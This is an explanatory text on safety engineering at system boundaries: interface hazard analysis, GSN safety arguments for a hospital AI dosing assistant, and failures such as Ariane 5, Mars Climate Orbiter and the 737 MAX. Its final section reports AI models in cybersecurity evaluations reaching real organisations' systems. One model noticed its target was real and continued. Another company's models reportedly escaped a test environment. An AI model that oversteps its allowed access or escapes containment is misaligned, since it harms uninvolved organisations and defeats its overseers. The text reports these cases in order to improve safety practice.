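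Another task, functional hazard analysis, gives analysts a procedure for examining an interface. They break the system into its major components and describe what each one does, what each interface connects and what passes through it. For each function, they ask what would happen if it stopped, worked poorly, malfunctioned, or happened at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and they trace the effects through to the final accident. In the standard's preliminary hazard analysis, analysts also check whether a software command could be accidental, missing, badly timed or of the wrong size.

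The next table applies these questions to the link between the ship and the helicopter. The owner is the organisation that must make sure somebody controls the hazard.

| What crosses the interface | What can go wrong | Effect | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck position, from ship to helicopter | The data are a second old on arrival | The helicopter hits a rising deck | Integrator, because either company could fix it |
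| Order to land, from ship to helicopter | An operator gives the order while people are on the deck | The helicopter injures someone | Shipbuilder, which can make the console require a clear deck |
| Fuel remaining, from helicopter to ship | The ship's display treats litres as kilograms | The crew overestimates the fuel by about a quarter and keeps the helicopter waiting too long | Integrator, because the two companies chose different units |
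| Radio energy from the ship's radar | It is too strong for the helicopter's electronics | The helicopter loses control near the deck | Shipbuilder, which can turn the radar off during landings |

All four problems can occur without a fault in either system, as with the bus stopping on the level crossing. Task 205 includes "system interactions that could create a hazard", and the British standard requires contractors to consider the undesired effects of normal functions, especially if they integrate systems. In practice, analysts have to ask whether the sender and the receiver agree on what each signal means, how old it may be, and how large it can get.

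Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires companies to write down and share what they know, and the questions in the American MIL-STD-882E can reveal what they left out. A contractor can use the two together, since Part 2 of the British standard has an annex on adopting the American one.

### The interface nobody owns in the dosing assistant

If the hospital bought its electronic prescribing system from a software supplier, three organisations contribute to the dosing assistant. None of them has a contract under the defence standard, but the standard's scopes are still useful for comparing their work.

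| Organisation | What it supplies | What it analyses | Closest scope of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The prescribing system | The system as clinicians use it to write orders themselves | Full, but only for that use |
| Model provider | Access to the model | The model's answers to the provider's own test questions | Reduced |
| Hospital | The standing instructions, the dose checker and the software that gathers patient details | Its own software and, if it does the job properly, how everything works together | Enhanced |

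In a defence project, the ministry would be the buyer and could hire an integrator to do the enhanced analysis. The hospital is both buyer and integrator. Nobody above it checks whether its scope of analysis is wide enough, and its software team may think it only has to analyse the programs it wrote.

If so, nobody is responsible for the interface between the patient's record and the model. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin, but nobody has asked about allergies yet, so the prescribing system leaves the allergy field empty. When a clinician opens the record, the system displays an amber warning beside the empty field. The hospital's software copies the contents of the field but not the warning, which exists only on the screen. The model receives the heading "Allergies" with nothing after it, treats the patient as having no allergies, and drafts an order for penicillin.

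The dose checker passes the draft because the dose is normal. The prescribing system handled the empty field as its designers intended, and the hospital's software copied it accurately. The provider never said how the model would interpret an empty field.

The software supplier and the provider can't be expected to find this hazard, because neither knows that its product is connected to the other's. The hospital's software team knows about the connection, but it tested only whether each field reached the model unchanged. The supplier may explain in its manual what an empty field means, but it wrote the manual for clinicians looking at a screen. Nobody recorded the assumption that the model would interpret the field as clinicians do.

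An analyst working through the questions in MIL-STD-882E would probably find this hazard, because allergy information crosses the interface and missing information is an obvious thing to ask about. Once the hospital accepts that it owns the interface, it can, without the provider's help, have its software block draft requests while the allergy field is empty.

The software supplier could undo this protection without knowing it exists. If an update replaced the empty field with a code such as "0", the hospital's check would find something in the field and let the request through. The model might then read "0" as meaning no allergies. The hospital therefore needs notice of changes to both the prescribing system and the model, and it has to repeat its interface analysis when either changes.

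### When the provider sells on standard terms

Under Defence Standard 00-056, the main contractor must pass the relevant safety requirements on to its subcontractors and show that the subcontractors have met them. The ministry's online guidance, *Safety Requirements and Contracts* (ASEMS, 2022), makes the contractor answerable for its subcontractors' work. The defence standard applies equally to off-the-shelf products, so buying one doesn't remove these duties. If the product follows a different standard that leaves something out, the contractor has to add safety requirements to fill the gap.

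A hospital has far less bargaining power than a defence ministry. Suppose the model provider offers every customer the same terms, under which it can update the model whenever it likes, promises nothing about medical uses, and shares only the test results it has already published. The hospital can accept these terms or go elsewhere, but it can't tell the provider what to analyse. Task 205 of MIL-STD-882E covers software that another company develops for a system, but it offers the hospital little help. It tells the contractor to obtain the results of each phase of development and, if the software needs a safety change, to ask the government's program manager to have the developer instructed to make it. The hospital can't see the provider's development work and has no program manager to ask.

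The ministry's guidance describes a more useful precedent, a winch bought off the shelf. The navy might use the winch to lower a lifeboat or to transfer supplies between ships at sea. The winch's maker doesn't need to analyse either use and can instead supply a safety summary that lists hazards such as trapped hands, failures such as sticking, and technical information such as load limits. Whoever builds the lifeboat system uses the summary to work out the risks of launching a lifeboat, and may fit a guard that keeps hands out of the winch.

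By the same reasoning, the hospital needs the provider to summarise what the model can be relied on to do and how it is known to fail, and to give notice when either changes. The provider doesn't need to analyse antibiotic prescribing. Published test results are a poor substitute for this summary. With a load limit, the lifeboat's designers know in advance which loads are safe, but a hospital that knows the model scored 95% on medical questions still can't predict which drafts will be wrong.

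The law may give some buyers a right to part of this information. According to ASEMS, Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who supplies an article for use at work to provide adequate information about what they designed or tested it for and how to use it safely. Suppliers must also pass on new information when they learn of a serious risk. ASEMS says they should allow for foreseeable mistakes and inattention, but not for wholly inappropriate uses. Foreseeable mistakes would seem to include a tired clinician approving a bad draft. It is uncertain whether a model running on the provider's own computers counts as an "article". A provider whose terms advised against medical use could also argue that drafting medication orders was inappropriate.

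If the provider makes no commitments, the hospital itself has to deal with each assumption it makes about the model. It can enforce some of them with its own software, as it does when it blocks requests with an empty allergy field. That block does the same job as the guard on the winch. The hospital can test other assumptions, such as whether the model lowers a dose when a patient's kidneys are failing. This testing amounts to an enhanced analysis of a product that the hospital didn't build and can't inspect. The hospital has to pay for it, possibly again after each update.

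Several hospitals could share that cost and use their combined spending to negotiate better terms. A hospital could also download a suitable model, if one is available, and run it on its own computers. It would then decide when to change versions, but it might know no more about how the model was likely to fail.

The hospital will still be left with some assumptions that it can neither enforce nor test. For example, it may have hundreds of past cases for common antibiotics but only two or three for a rarely used drug, which is too few to show that the model drafts orders for that drug well. The hospital can avoid depending on that assumption by limiting the assistant to drugs with enough cases to test and having clinicians write the other orders.

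## How does a safety argument state its boundary?

If the hospital relies on assumptions, it has to record them where the people judging its safety argument will see them. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the diagram notation for such arguments, has symbols for recording assumptions. It began at the University of York in the early 1990s, and a group of its users, the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), now maintains the rules. Version 3 is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

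### The symbols

| Element | Symbol | What it presents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | An explanation of how lower claims support a higher one |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | A reference to information, or a statement, that helps the reader interpret the argument |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsubstantiated |
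| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a claim or strategy |

The most general claim goes at the top and the most detailed claims at the bottom, where evidence supports them. Solid-headed arrows run from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run from a claim or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications.

Authors state the boundary mainly through context and assumptions. In the standard, a context element "presents a contextual artefact", which can be a reference to information or a statement. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", so the author offers no argument or evidence for it.

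Context and assumptions apply to the whole argument beneath the claim or strategy they accompany. An author who puts "adult patients only" beside the top claim doesn't need to repeat it lower down, and nothing lower down should contradict it. A justification applies only to the element beside it.

People writing safety arguments sometimes record as context what should be a solution or an assumption. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million per year. A fault tree, which shows how smaller failures could combine into a larger one, is evidence for that claim and belongs in a solution. The statement "The system has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once, belongs in an assumption.

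### An argument for the dosing assistant

The table shows a small argument for the dosing assistant, with the boundary around the model and the hospital software.

| Label | Element | Text | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Claim | The dosing assistant is acceptably safe for drafting orders on the adult wards | Top |
| C1 | Context | Dosing assistant: the model and software in the hospital's system description | Beside G1 |
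| C2 | Context | Adult wards: the twelve wards in the hospital's plan, for patients aged 18 or over | Beside G1 |
| A1 | Assumption | A clinician reviews every draft before approving it | Beside G1 |
| S1 | Strategy | Argue over each hazard | Under G1 |
| C3 | Context | The hospital's hazard list | Beside S1 |
| G2 | Claim | Drafts with too high a dose are rare enough | Under S1 |
| A2 | Assumption | The weights in patients' files are correct | Beside G2 |
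| G3 | Claim | Drafts based on another patient's record are rare enough | Under S1 |
| G4 | Claim | The model drafts suitable doses for the details it receives (evidence: tests on 400 past cases) | Under G2 |
| A3 | Assumption | The model answering requests is the version the hospital tested | Beside G4 |
| G5 | Claim | The dose checker blocks doses above the maximum for the recorded age and weight (evidence: tests of the checker) | Under G2 |
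| G6 | Claim | The software takes every detail from the file the clinician has open (evidence: software tests) | Under G3 |

Suppose the provider replaces the model overnight, so that A3 is false. The 400 tests describe a model that the hospital no longer uses, so the claim that the model drafts suitable doses (G4) loses its support. The working group lists this among the common weaknesses of safety arguments, because test results for one version of a program may not be relevant to the next. The dose checker still works, but it ignores kidney function, so it can't support the claim about high doses (G2) by itself. G2 and the top claim therefore lose support too. The claims about the checker and about other patients' records are unaffected. The new model may draft better doses, but the hospital has no evidence of that yet.

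The assumption about weights (A2) would fail differently. If a patient's recorded weight is too high, the model may still draft a suitable dose for that weight and the checker apply the right limit. Both lower claims would then be true, but they would no longer show that the dose suits the patient.

If clinicians stop reviewing drafts (A1), every claim below the top one could remain true, since wrong drafts would be as rare as before. But the hospital judged them "rare enough" because it assumed a clinician would catch some of them. When the hospital listed its hazards, it had to assume that a clinician might approve anything. But its safety argument depends on the clinician's review, so the hospital has to state that dependence explicitly.

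Where an assumption sits in the diagram affects how much the hospital has to recheck. If A3 were beside the top claim, it would apply to every claim in the argument, including the one about which file the software reads. A team following the diagram might repeat tests that have nothing to do with the model. Each assumption is better placed beside the lowest claim or strategy that covers everything depending on it.

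### Does context explain a term or make a claim?

The hazard list (C3) tells readers which hazards the argument covers, and the strategy works only if that list is complete. If the list omits the case in which the model reads an empty allergy field as "no allergies", the assistant could draft a penicillin prescription for someone who is allergic to it, even if every claim about the listed hazards is true.

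Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument Confidence*, asked whether adding such a list as context amounts to claiming that it is complete. He considered a claim that a control system is safe, with the system's definition as context. The argument's author might be asserting that the system in use matches the definition, identifying the system, or giving readers a document to consult. Someone has to check an assertion, because a false premise undermines the conclusion. Identifying a system is neither true nor false. Referring readers to a document has no definite effect on the argument, because they could look up anything in it.

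Under the GSN standard, authors should not use context for information meant to support a claim. Graydon concluded that this rules out reading context as an assertion. But the "assured safety arguments" that Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed in 2011 rely on that reading. According to Graydon, an author who uses a hazard list as context in such an argument implicitly asserts that the list is appropriate and trustworthy. Kelly had also written one of the first specifications of GSN, so even people closely involved with the notation had used context in conflicting ways.

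Graydon describes how this could lead reviewers to miss a hazard. One reviewer examines the top of an argument and thinks the hazard list only explains the word "hazards", so it needs no checking. Another examines a lower part, thinks the argument claims the list is complete, and assumes the first reviewer has checked that claim, so neither checks it. At the hospital, a pharmacist and a software engineer could easily divide the work this way and miss the allergy hazard. The reviewer scenario is hypothetical, and Graydon doesn't cite an accident caused by such a misunderstanding.

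The 2021 standard doesn't settle the matter. It still doesn't allow authors to use context to support a claim, but it also describes a contextual statement as something that "makes an assertion in the argument structure".

### Making hidden claims visible

Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms. Each context element would consist of a term and its explanation, and readers would judge the argument as if the explanation replaced the term. A term couldn't have two meanings in the same part of the argument. Writers would also avoid wording that suggests more than they have shown, for example by writing "identified hazards" instead of "all hazards".

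The hospital would then write "Identified hazards: the hazards in version 6 of the hazard log". It would add a separate claim, "The hazard log contains every credible hazard", and support it with evidence, such as a record of how a pharmacist, a nurse and an engineer searched for hazards. A reviewer who doubts that the log is complete can then challenge a specific claim, but arguments get longer. Graydon found no published use of context that his method couldn't replace, but he acknowledges that few examples have been published.

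The 2011 proposal instead moves such questions into a separate confidence argument, which gives reasons for trusting parts of the main one. In 2021, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group added a solid square as the symbol for this. A square on a context element points to an argument that the document is trustworthy, while a square on the arrow leading to the element points to an argument that the document is appropriate for the claim.

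The standard illustrates both with an invented insulin pump. The pump's design document might be untrustworthy because someone used the wrong version or the word processor introduced an error. Testing the finished pump should reveal either problem. The document might also be inappropriate because a patient has altered the pump. The standard responds that no tampering has been reported and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it.

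For the dosing assistant, it is harder to argue that the system description is appropriate. Even if the hospital wrote a perfect description, the provider could later change the model. The document would be as trustworthy as before, but it would no longer describe the assistant accurately.

The completeness of the hazard list is better stated as an explicit claim on the main diagram, where reviewers will see it, because one missing hazard can undermine the top claim. Details such as document versions would clutter the diagram, so they are better covered in a confidence argument.

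GSN also lets reviewers record challenges. A dashed arrow runs from a counterclaim or piece of evidence to whatever it challenges, which can be an assumption, a context element or another arrow. A cross marks anything that a challenge has defeated. If a pharmacist discovers that the provider has changed the model, the provider's notice is evidence against A3, which gets a cross. The test results are still accurate, so the pharmacist shouldn't challenge them, but the link between them and the claim about today's model has failed.

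Someone can also dispute a challenge. If the provider shows that it changed only its billing software, the hospital can remove the cross from A3. In the working group's example, a challenge counts as successful until someone defeats it, but an organisation can choose to leave a doubt open while it investigates. Either way, later readers can see what people doubted and how they resolved it.

When one organisation's argument relies on another's, the GSN standard also requires whoever joins them to check that their contexts are compatible, including any context that applies from higher up in either argument. In GSN, a supplier can publish its claims and their context while keeping the rest of its argument private. Suppose a provider claims that its model calculates doses correctly, in the context of American drug labels. A British hospital can't use that claim to support its own without checking,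 because the hospital's drug database may set different limits.

### Testing an assumption

An assumption can be unsafe to rely on even when it is written down. The hospital can test each one by asking who could tell if it were false, what evidence would show this, how soon, and what would happen then.

| Assumption | Who could know it is false? | What would show it? | How soon? | What happens then? |
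|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every draft (A1) | Ward managers | Approvals within a second or two of the draft appearing | Within a week, if someone checks the records | The ward stops using the assistant until its managers fix the problem |
| Recorded weights are correct (A2) | The nurse who next weighs the patient | A large, unexplained difference | Perhaps days, after the patient has had the medicine | The software blocks drafts until someone confirms the weight |
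| The model is the tested version (A3) | The provider | A notice, or a change in the hospital's nightly test results | Up to a day if there is no notice | The hospital switches the assistant off and repeats its tests |

The hospital should compare how long a problem takes to discover with how long it takes to hurt someone. If the provider changes the model just after the nightly test, the hospital could use the untested version for almost 24 hours. At 300 drafts a day, that is nearly 300 drafts, and patients would receive many of the medicines in them before anyone noticed. The pilots of the Tupolev that crashed in Moscow believed that the thrust reversers were working, and they were not warned in time.

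When the warning would come too late, the hospital should replace the assumption with something it can enforce. If the provider labels each reply with the model's version, the hospital's software can reject replies from any version it hasn't tested. A3 then becomes a claim the hospital can support by testing its software. This leaves a smaller assumption, that the provider labels its replies correctly.

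The assumption about clinicians (A1) also needs to become a claim, because the top claim depends heavily on it. Approval times can show that someone didn't read a draft, but a clinician can look at a draft for a minute and still miss a mistake. The hospital could include wrong drafts for fictional patients in a training exercise and count how many the clinicians catch, though they may be more careful when they know it is an exercise.

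Some assumptions can't be checked by anyone. If the provider keeps its test cases private, one such assumption is that the hospital's patients resemble those cases. The hospital shouldn't base its argument on such an assumption when it can test the model on its own past cases.

### Choosing the scope

The statement that the argument covers patients aged 18 or over (C2) is a choice about scope, so it can't be false. If a 16-year-old is treated on an adult ward, the argument doesn't cover that patient. By contrast, "Only adults are treated on these wards" is an assumption about the world, and the 16-year-old's treatment there would prove it false.

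Readers can easily confuse a limit on what an argument covers with an assumption about how the system will be used. In another of Graydon's examples, a reviewer takes a description of a system's operating context as a limit on the argument, and so sees no need to check whether it is true. Another person reads it as an accepted fact about how people will use the system, and thinks a reviewer has already checked it. Writers can avoid this confusion by writing "this argument covers adults" for a limit they have chosen and "the ward admits only adults" for an assumption.

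The scope of a safety argument can still be too narrow to be useful. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of an argument that a system "is safe on Tuesdays", which would not justify using the system all week. The hospital could make its top claim much easier to support by covering only healthy 30-year-olds who need one common antibiotic, but the argument would then not apply to most of the hospital's patients.

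Every choice of scope also needs a way to keep people within it. The hospital can have its software enforce the age limit or assume that staff will remember it. If it relies on staff, it should record that assumption and ask the same questions about it as about its other assumptions.

### Operating limits in claims about AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 112 studies and finds that claims in AI safety cases are most often conditional. It sorts claims with operating limits into several types, shown here with examples adapted to the dosing assistant.

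| Type of claim | Version for the dosing assistant |
|---|---|
| Constrained: safe under stated conditions | The assistant is safe for adult patients when it uses details from the hospital's own records |
| Envelope-constrained: safe within tested limits, with a safe response outside them | The assistant is safe while its nightly test results stay above an agreed level, and it switches off if they fall below it |
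| Capability-limited by outside controls | The assistant can't put an order on the nurse's chart without a clinician's approval |
| Capability-limited by the model's own behaviour | The model refuses to give advice about anything except the order it is drafting |

According to Lee and colleagues, a claim about operating conditions needs evidence that something enforces them. A claim about limited capabilities needs an inspection of whatever limits them, or tests in which people try to get around the limits. If a separate filter blocks unwanted advice, the claim is about a control outside the model, even if users see the same refusal the model itself might have given.

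The hospital can support the claim about the nurse's chart by inspecting and testing its own software. The claim about the model's refusals is weaker because it depends on behaviour that the hospital can't inspect and that an update could change. Lee and colleagues cite such updates as a reason an AI safety case can't rely on a fixed, approved version the way a safety case for aircraft software can.

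They also found that 10% or fewer of the studies linked claims to monitoring during use and to decisions about what to do with the results. So most of the studies don't explain how anyone would find out that a system had gone outside its stated limits, or what would happen next.

They could have stated the limits of their own example more clearly. In a pilot for assessing government tenders, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. The top claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one "on relevant performance and integrity metrics". It doesn't specify the model or the kinds of tender it covers, so a reader can't tell from the claim whether it would still apply to a different model. The evidence is also limited. On 200 invented tenders, the average inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. If those percentages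 count tenders, the difference is less than one tender.

Software could check some limits if authors wrote them in a form it can read. Graydon mentions work by Matsuno and Taguchi that treats context elements in reusable arguments as declarations of variables and the types of value they can take. Lee and colleagues describe a proposal by Cârlan and others to link claims to live measurements. The hospital could combine these ideas by storing the tested model's version and the minimum age as data. A program could then compare them with each request and flag the claims that no longer applied. People who know the wards would still have to check whether the hazard log was complete, because the program couldn't.

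## What happens when an assumption at the boundary is false?

Engineers can hold a false assumption about a system's surroundings for years without ill effects. It causes problems when the surroundings change or when someone starts to depend on the part that was wrong. Official investigations describe this in two space missions and a passenger aircraft, and an AI company has published its own account of a more recent case. Nobody was hurt in the space missions, but a failed mission also counts as a loss under Leveson and Thomas's definition.

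### Ariane 5: software from an earlier rocket

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the explosion to a piece of software that Ariane 5 didn't need. It reports that the rocket's inertial reference system, which measures its orientation and movement, was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4.

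Part of the software aligns this system before launch by working out which way is down and which way is north. Its results are meaningless after liftoff, but on Ariane 4 engineers let it run for about 40 seconds of flight so that, if someone halted the countdown in its last seconds, the launch team could resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

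While it runs, the alignment function calculates a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this number from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from

−2¹⁵ = −32,768 to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767.

Ariane 4 couldn't gain enough horizontal velocity in 40 seconds to exceed this range, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, and about ten seconds before the alignment function was due to stop, the number became too large to convert and the backup unit's computer shut down. The active unit, running the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later and sent out diagnostic data. The rocket's main computer processed this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

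The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about one of the three, the horizontal bias. They didn't give their reasons in the source code, and the Board concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. Project partners at several levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. The partners had also agreed to omit Ariane 5's trajectory from the unit's specification.

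The specification did not include the trajectory, so there was no requirement to test the unit with it. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions but never with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. Engineers could have run that test on the ground by feeding simulated acceleration signals into the unit while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation, and the Board was confident that this would have exposed the fault. Simulations of the whole flight could also have exposed it, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real units, partly because the units had already passed their own tests. After the explosion, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

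The backup did not help because the designers had also assumed that faults would be random hardware failures, which usually affect one unit and leave the other healthy. They therefore specified that a unit should shut down after any software error. But both copies share any design error, and this one disabled both almost at once.

The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives and check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use. It also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its limits. If the alignment function had come with a note that it worked only up to a given horizontal velocity, Ariane 5's engineers could have compared that limit with their rocket's trajectory.

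### Mars Climate Orbiter: two units for one number

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter disappeared on 23 September 1999 as it was entering orbit around Mars. Lockheed Martin Astronautics had built the spacecraft and operated it from Denver, while navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its course.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels. Pressure from sunlight made them build up momentum, and the spacecraft periodically fired small thrusters to remove it. Each firing also changed the spacecraft's course slightly. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so for a firing of 10 pound-seconds:

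- the actual impulse was 10 × 4.45 = 44.5 newton-seconds
- the navigation software read it as 10 newton-seconds

The navigators therefore underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45, as NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains.

Both Mars teams had the same document, which stated the assumption. The shipbuilder and helicopter maker in the earlier example could have found their mismatch by comparing records, but the Mars teams would have had to compare the file itself with the specification. The mishap board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

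The spacecraft's own computer also did a similar calculation, in the correct units, and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth. According to NASA, comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error, but the navigators didn't know the figures existed until long after launch. They had assumed that the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, which may be why they learned too little about the new one.

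That assumption also hid a difference in the solar panels. Mars Global Surveyor's panels were symmetrical, while the orbiter had a single panel that caught sunlight unevenly. Engineers had planned to turn the orbiter over once a day to cancel the effect, but decided this wasn't necessary and didn't tell the navigators. As a result, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and each firing added to the error.

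The navigators had about five months' warning. Formatting errors made the file unusable until April 1999, and within a week of starting to use it they could see that something was wrong. They couldn't measure the error directly. They tracked the spacecraft through the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows movement towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. They also discussed the problem by email instead of filing a formal report. Meanwhile, the figures for the spacecraft's closest approach to Mars kept falling:

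| When | Lowest altitude on first approach |
|---|---|
| Target for the course correction in mid-September | 226 km |
| Estimates during the final week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Recalculated after the loss | 57 km |

Mars Climate Orbiter could survive down to an altitude of about 80 km. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed one more trajectory correction but had never prepared the procedures for it. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, director Edward Stone emphasised the laboratory's failure to recognise and correct a simple error. That emphasis seems right, because people will sometimes use the wrong units and a project needs a way to catch the mistake before the spacecraft arrives.

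### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots as the main safeguard

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on each flight a false reading from one sensor activated the same automatic function.

The MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough to activate MCAS. If the pilots used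 their trim switches to raise the nose and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because of four assumptions about pilots: they would readily recognise the problem and counteract it with the normal controls; they wouldn't need exceptional skill or strength; they would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls; and they would follow procedures they had memorised. Boeing recorded these assumptions and used them for all its aircraft models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

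To check the rating, Boeing had pilots in a simulator respond to a stabilizer that moved as MCAS would have moved it, but didn't simulate the cause. A false sensor reading would also have set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, rather than the single one tested in the simulator. The table shows what happened on three flights, including the one before the Lion Air accident. It draws on the NTSB's summary of preliminary reports by the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

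| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight of the same aircraft | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, then cut off the stabilizer's electric motor and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few completely | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Cut off the motor while the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down; the motor was apparently on again just before the final dive | Crashed |

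None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the Lion Air crew that landed safely, so that landing was not evidence that the assumption was true. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the report addressed the gap between the assumptions and the crews' experience and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

Boeing also kept its assumptions the same when it changed the aircraft. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing had analysed a version of MCAS that acted only at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. It considered high speed the critical case and didn't update the safety assessment. The team's chair said MCAS went from a relatively benign system to "a much more aggressive system". The JATR found no documented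 safety analysis of the later versions. According to the NTSB, pilots did reassess the hazard in a simulator after a revision in March 2016, and Boeing kept the same rating. But none of Boeing's simulator tests examined the combined effect of all the alerts.

Boeing also concluded that repeated false activations of MCAS were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the aircraft to normal trim each time. In a review before the aircraft returned to service, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. According to the JATR, MCAS could not compare the sensors and reject a bad reading, and Boeing had relied on pilots before trying to eliminate the hazard, contrary to its own instructions for safe design.

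Boeing also left a gap by analysing only the worst case of sensor failure, the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other. That combination was already catastrophic, so Boeing didn't revise the study when it added MCAS. But MCAS had made a single false reading much more dangerous, and the study didn't cover single failures. Leveson's worst-case rule doesn't justify this shortcut, because the rule applies to conditions in the environment. Analysts still have to consider each way the system could reach a hazardous state.

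Pilots also lacked information they needed to act as a safeguard. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual. The FAA board that assessed pilot training was therefore not fully aware of the function. The JATR recommended that future assessments of design changes treat the flight crew and maintenance crew as parts of the aircraft system. Manufacturers would then need evidence of how crews respond. A good test for MCAS would have put airline pilots in a simulator with one false sensor reading and all the resulting alerts.

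### AI tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can attack computer systems, so they can decide which safeguards it needs. They usually run these tests on an invented network, assuming that nothing the model does can affect a real one.

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had wrongly assumed in some of its tests that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment, and the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had none, but the connection was open. Starting in April, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, they reached a database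 with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had created for the exercise ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the incidents.

The assumption was written down only in the models' instructions, where it was presented as a fact. Neither company discovered the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its old tests in July. Anthropic started that review because OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to get through a barrier. Anthropic lists checks that would have helped, such as testing every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests.

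Because the environment was supposed to be closed, Anthropic ran the models without the filters and monitoring it uses for released versions. That is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but it left containment and the models' own safety training as the main protections. The training gave mixed results. One model identified a target as real in its written reasoning and continued. Another considered that its target might be real but rejected the idea. A third stopped once it had evidence that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

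Anthropic was describing its own mistake and has an interest in how others interpret it. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to make the models behave as intended. The basic sequence of events is less open to dispute than this interpretation, since the company had little reason to invent breaches of other people's systems. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

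The test environment was an enabling system, like the flight simulator in the earlier example, but it was connected directly to the people it could harm before the developer had finished deciding how to make the product safe. A safety analysis that started with the released model would therefore have begun too late.

### Comparing the failures

| Case | False assumption | Where people recorded it | Why it was false | Check that could have exposed it |
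|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | The horizontal bias will stay within range | In project documents, but not in the source code | The new rocket gained horizontal velocity faster | Testing the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The file gives impulse in newton-seconds | In the interface specification | The ground software used pound-seconds | Comparing a real file with the specification |
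| 737 MAX | Pilots will quickly recognise and correct a false activation | In the hazard assessment and FAA guidance | Crews faced several alerts at once | Simulating the false sensor reading with all its effects |
| Anthropic's tests | The models have no internet access | In the instructions to the models | The test machines had a live connection | Trying every route to the internet first |

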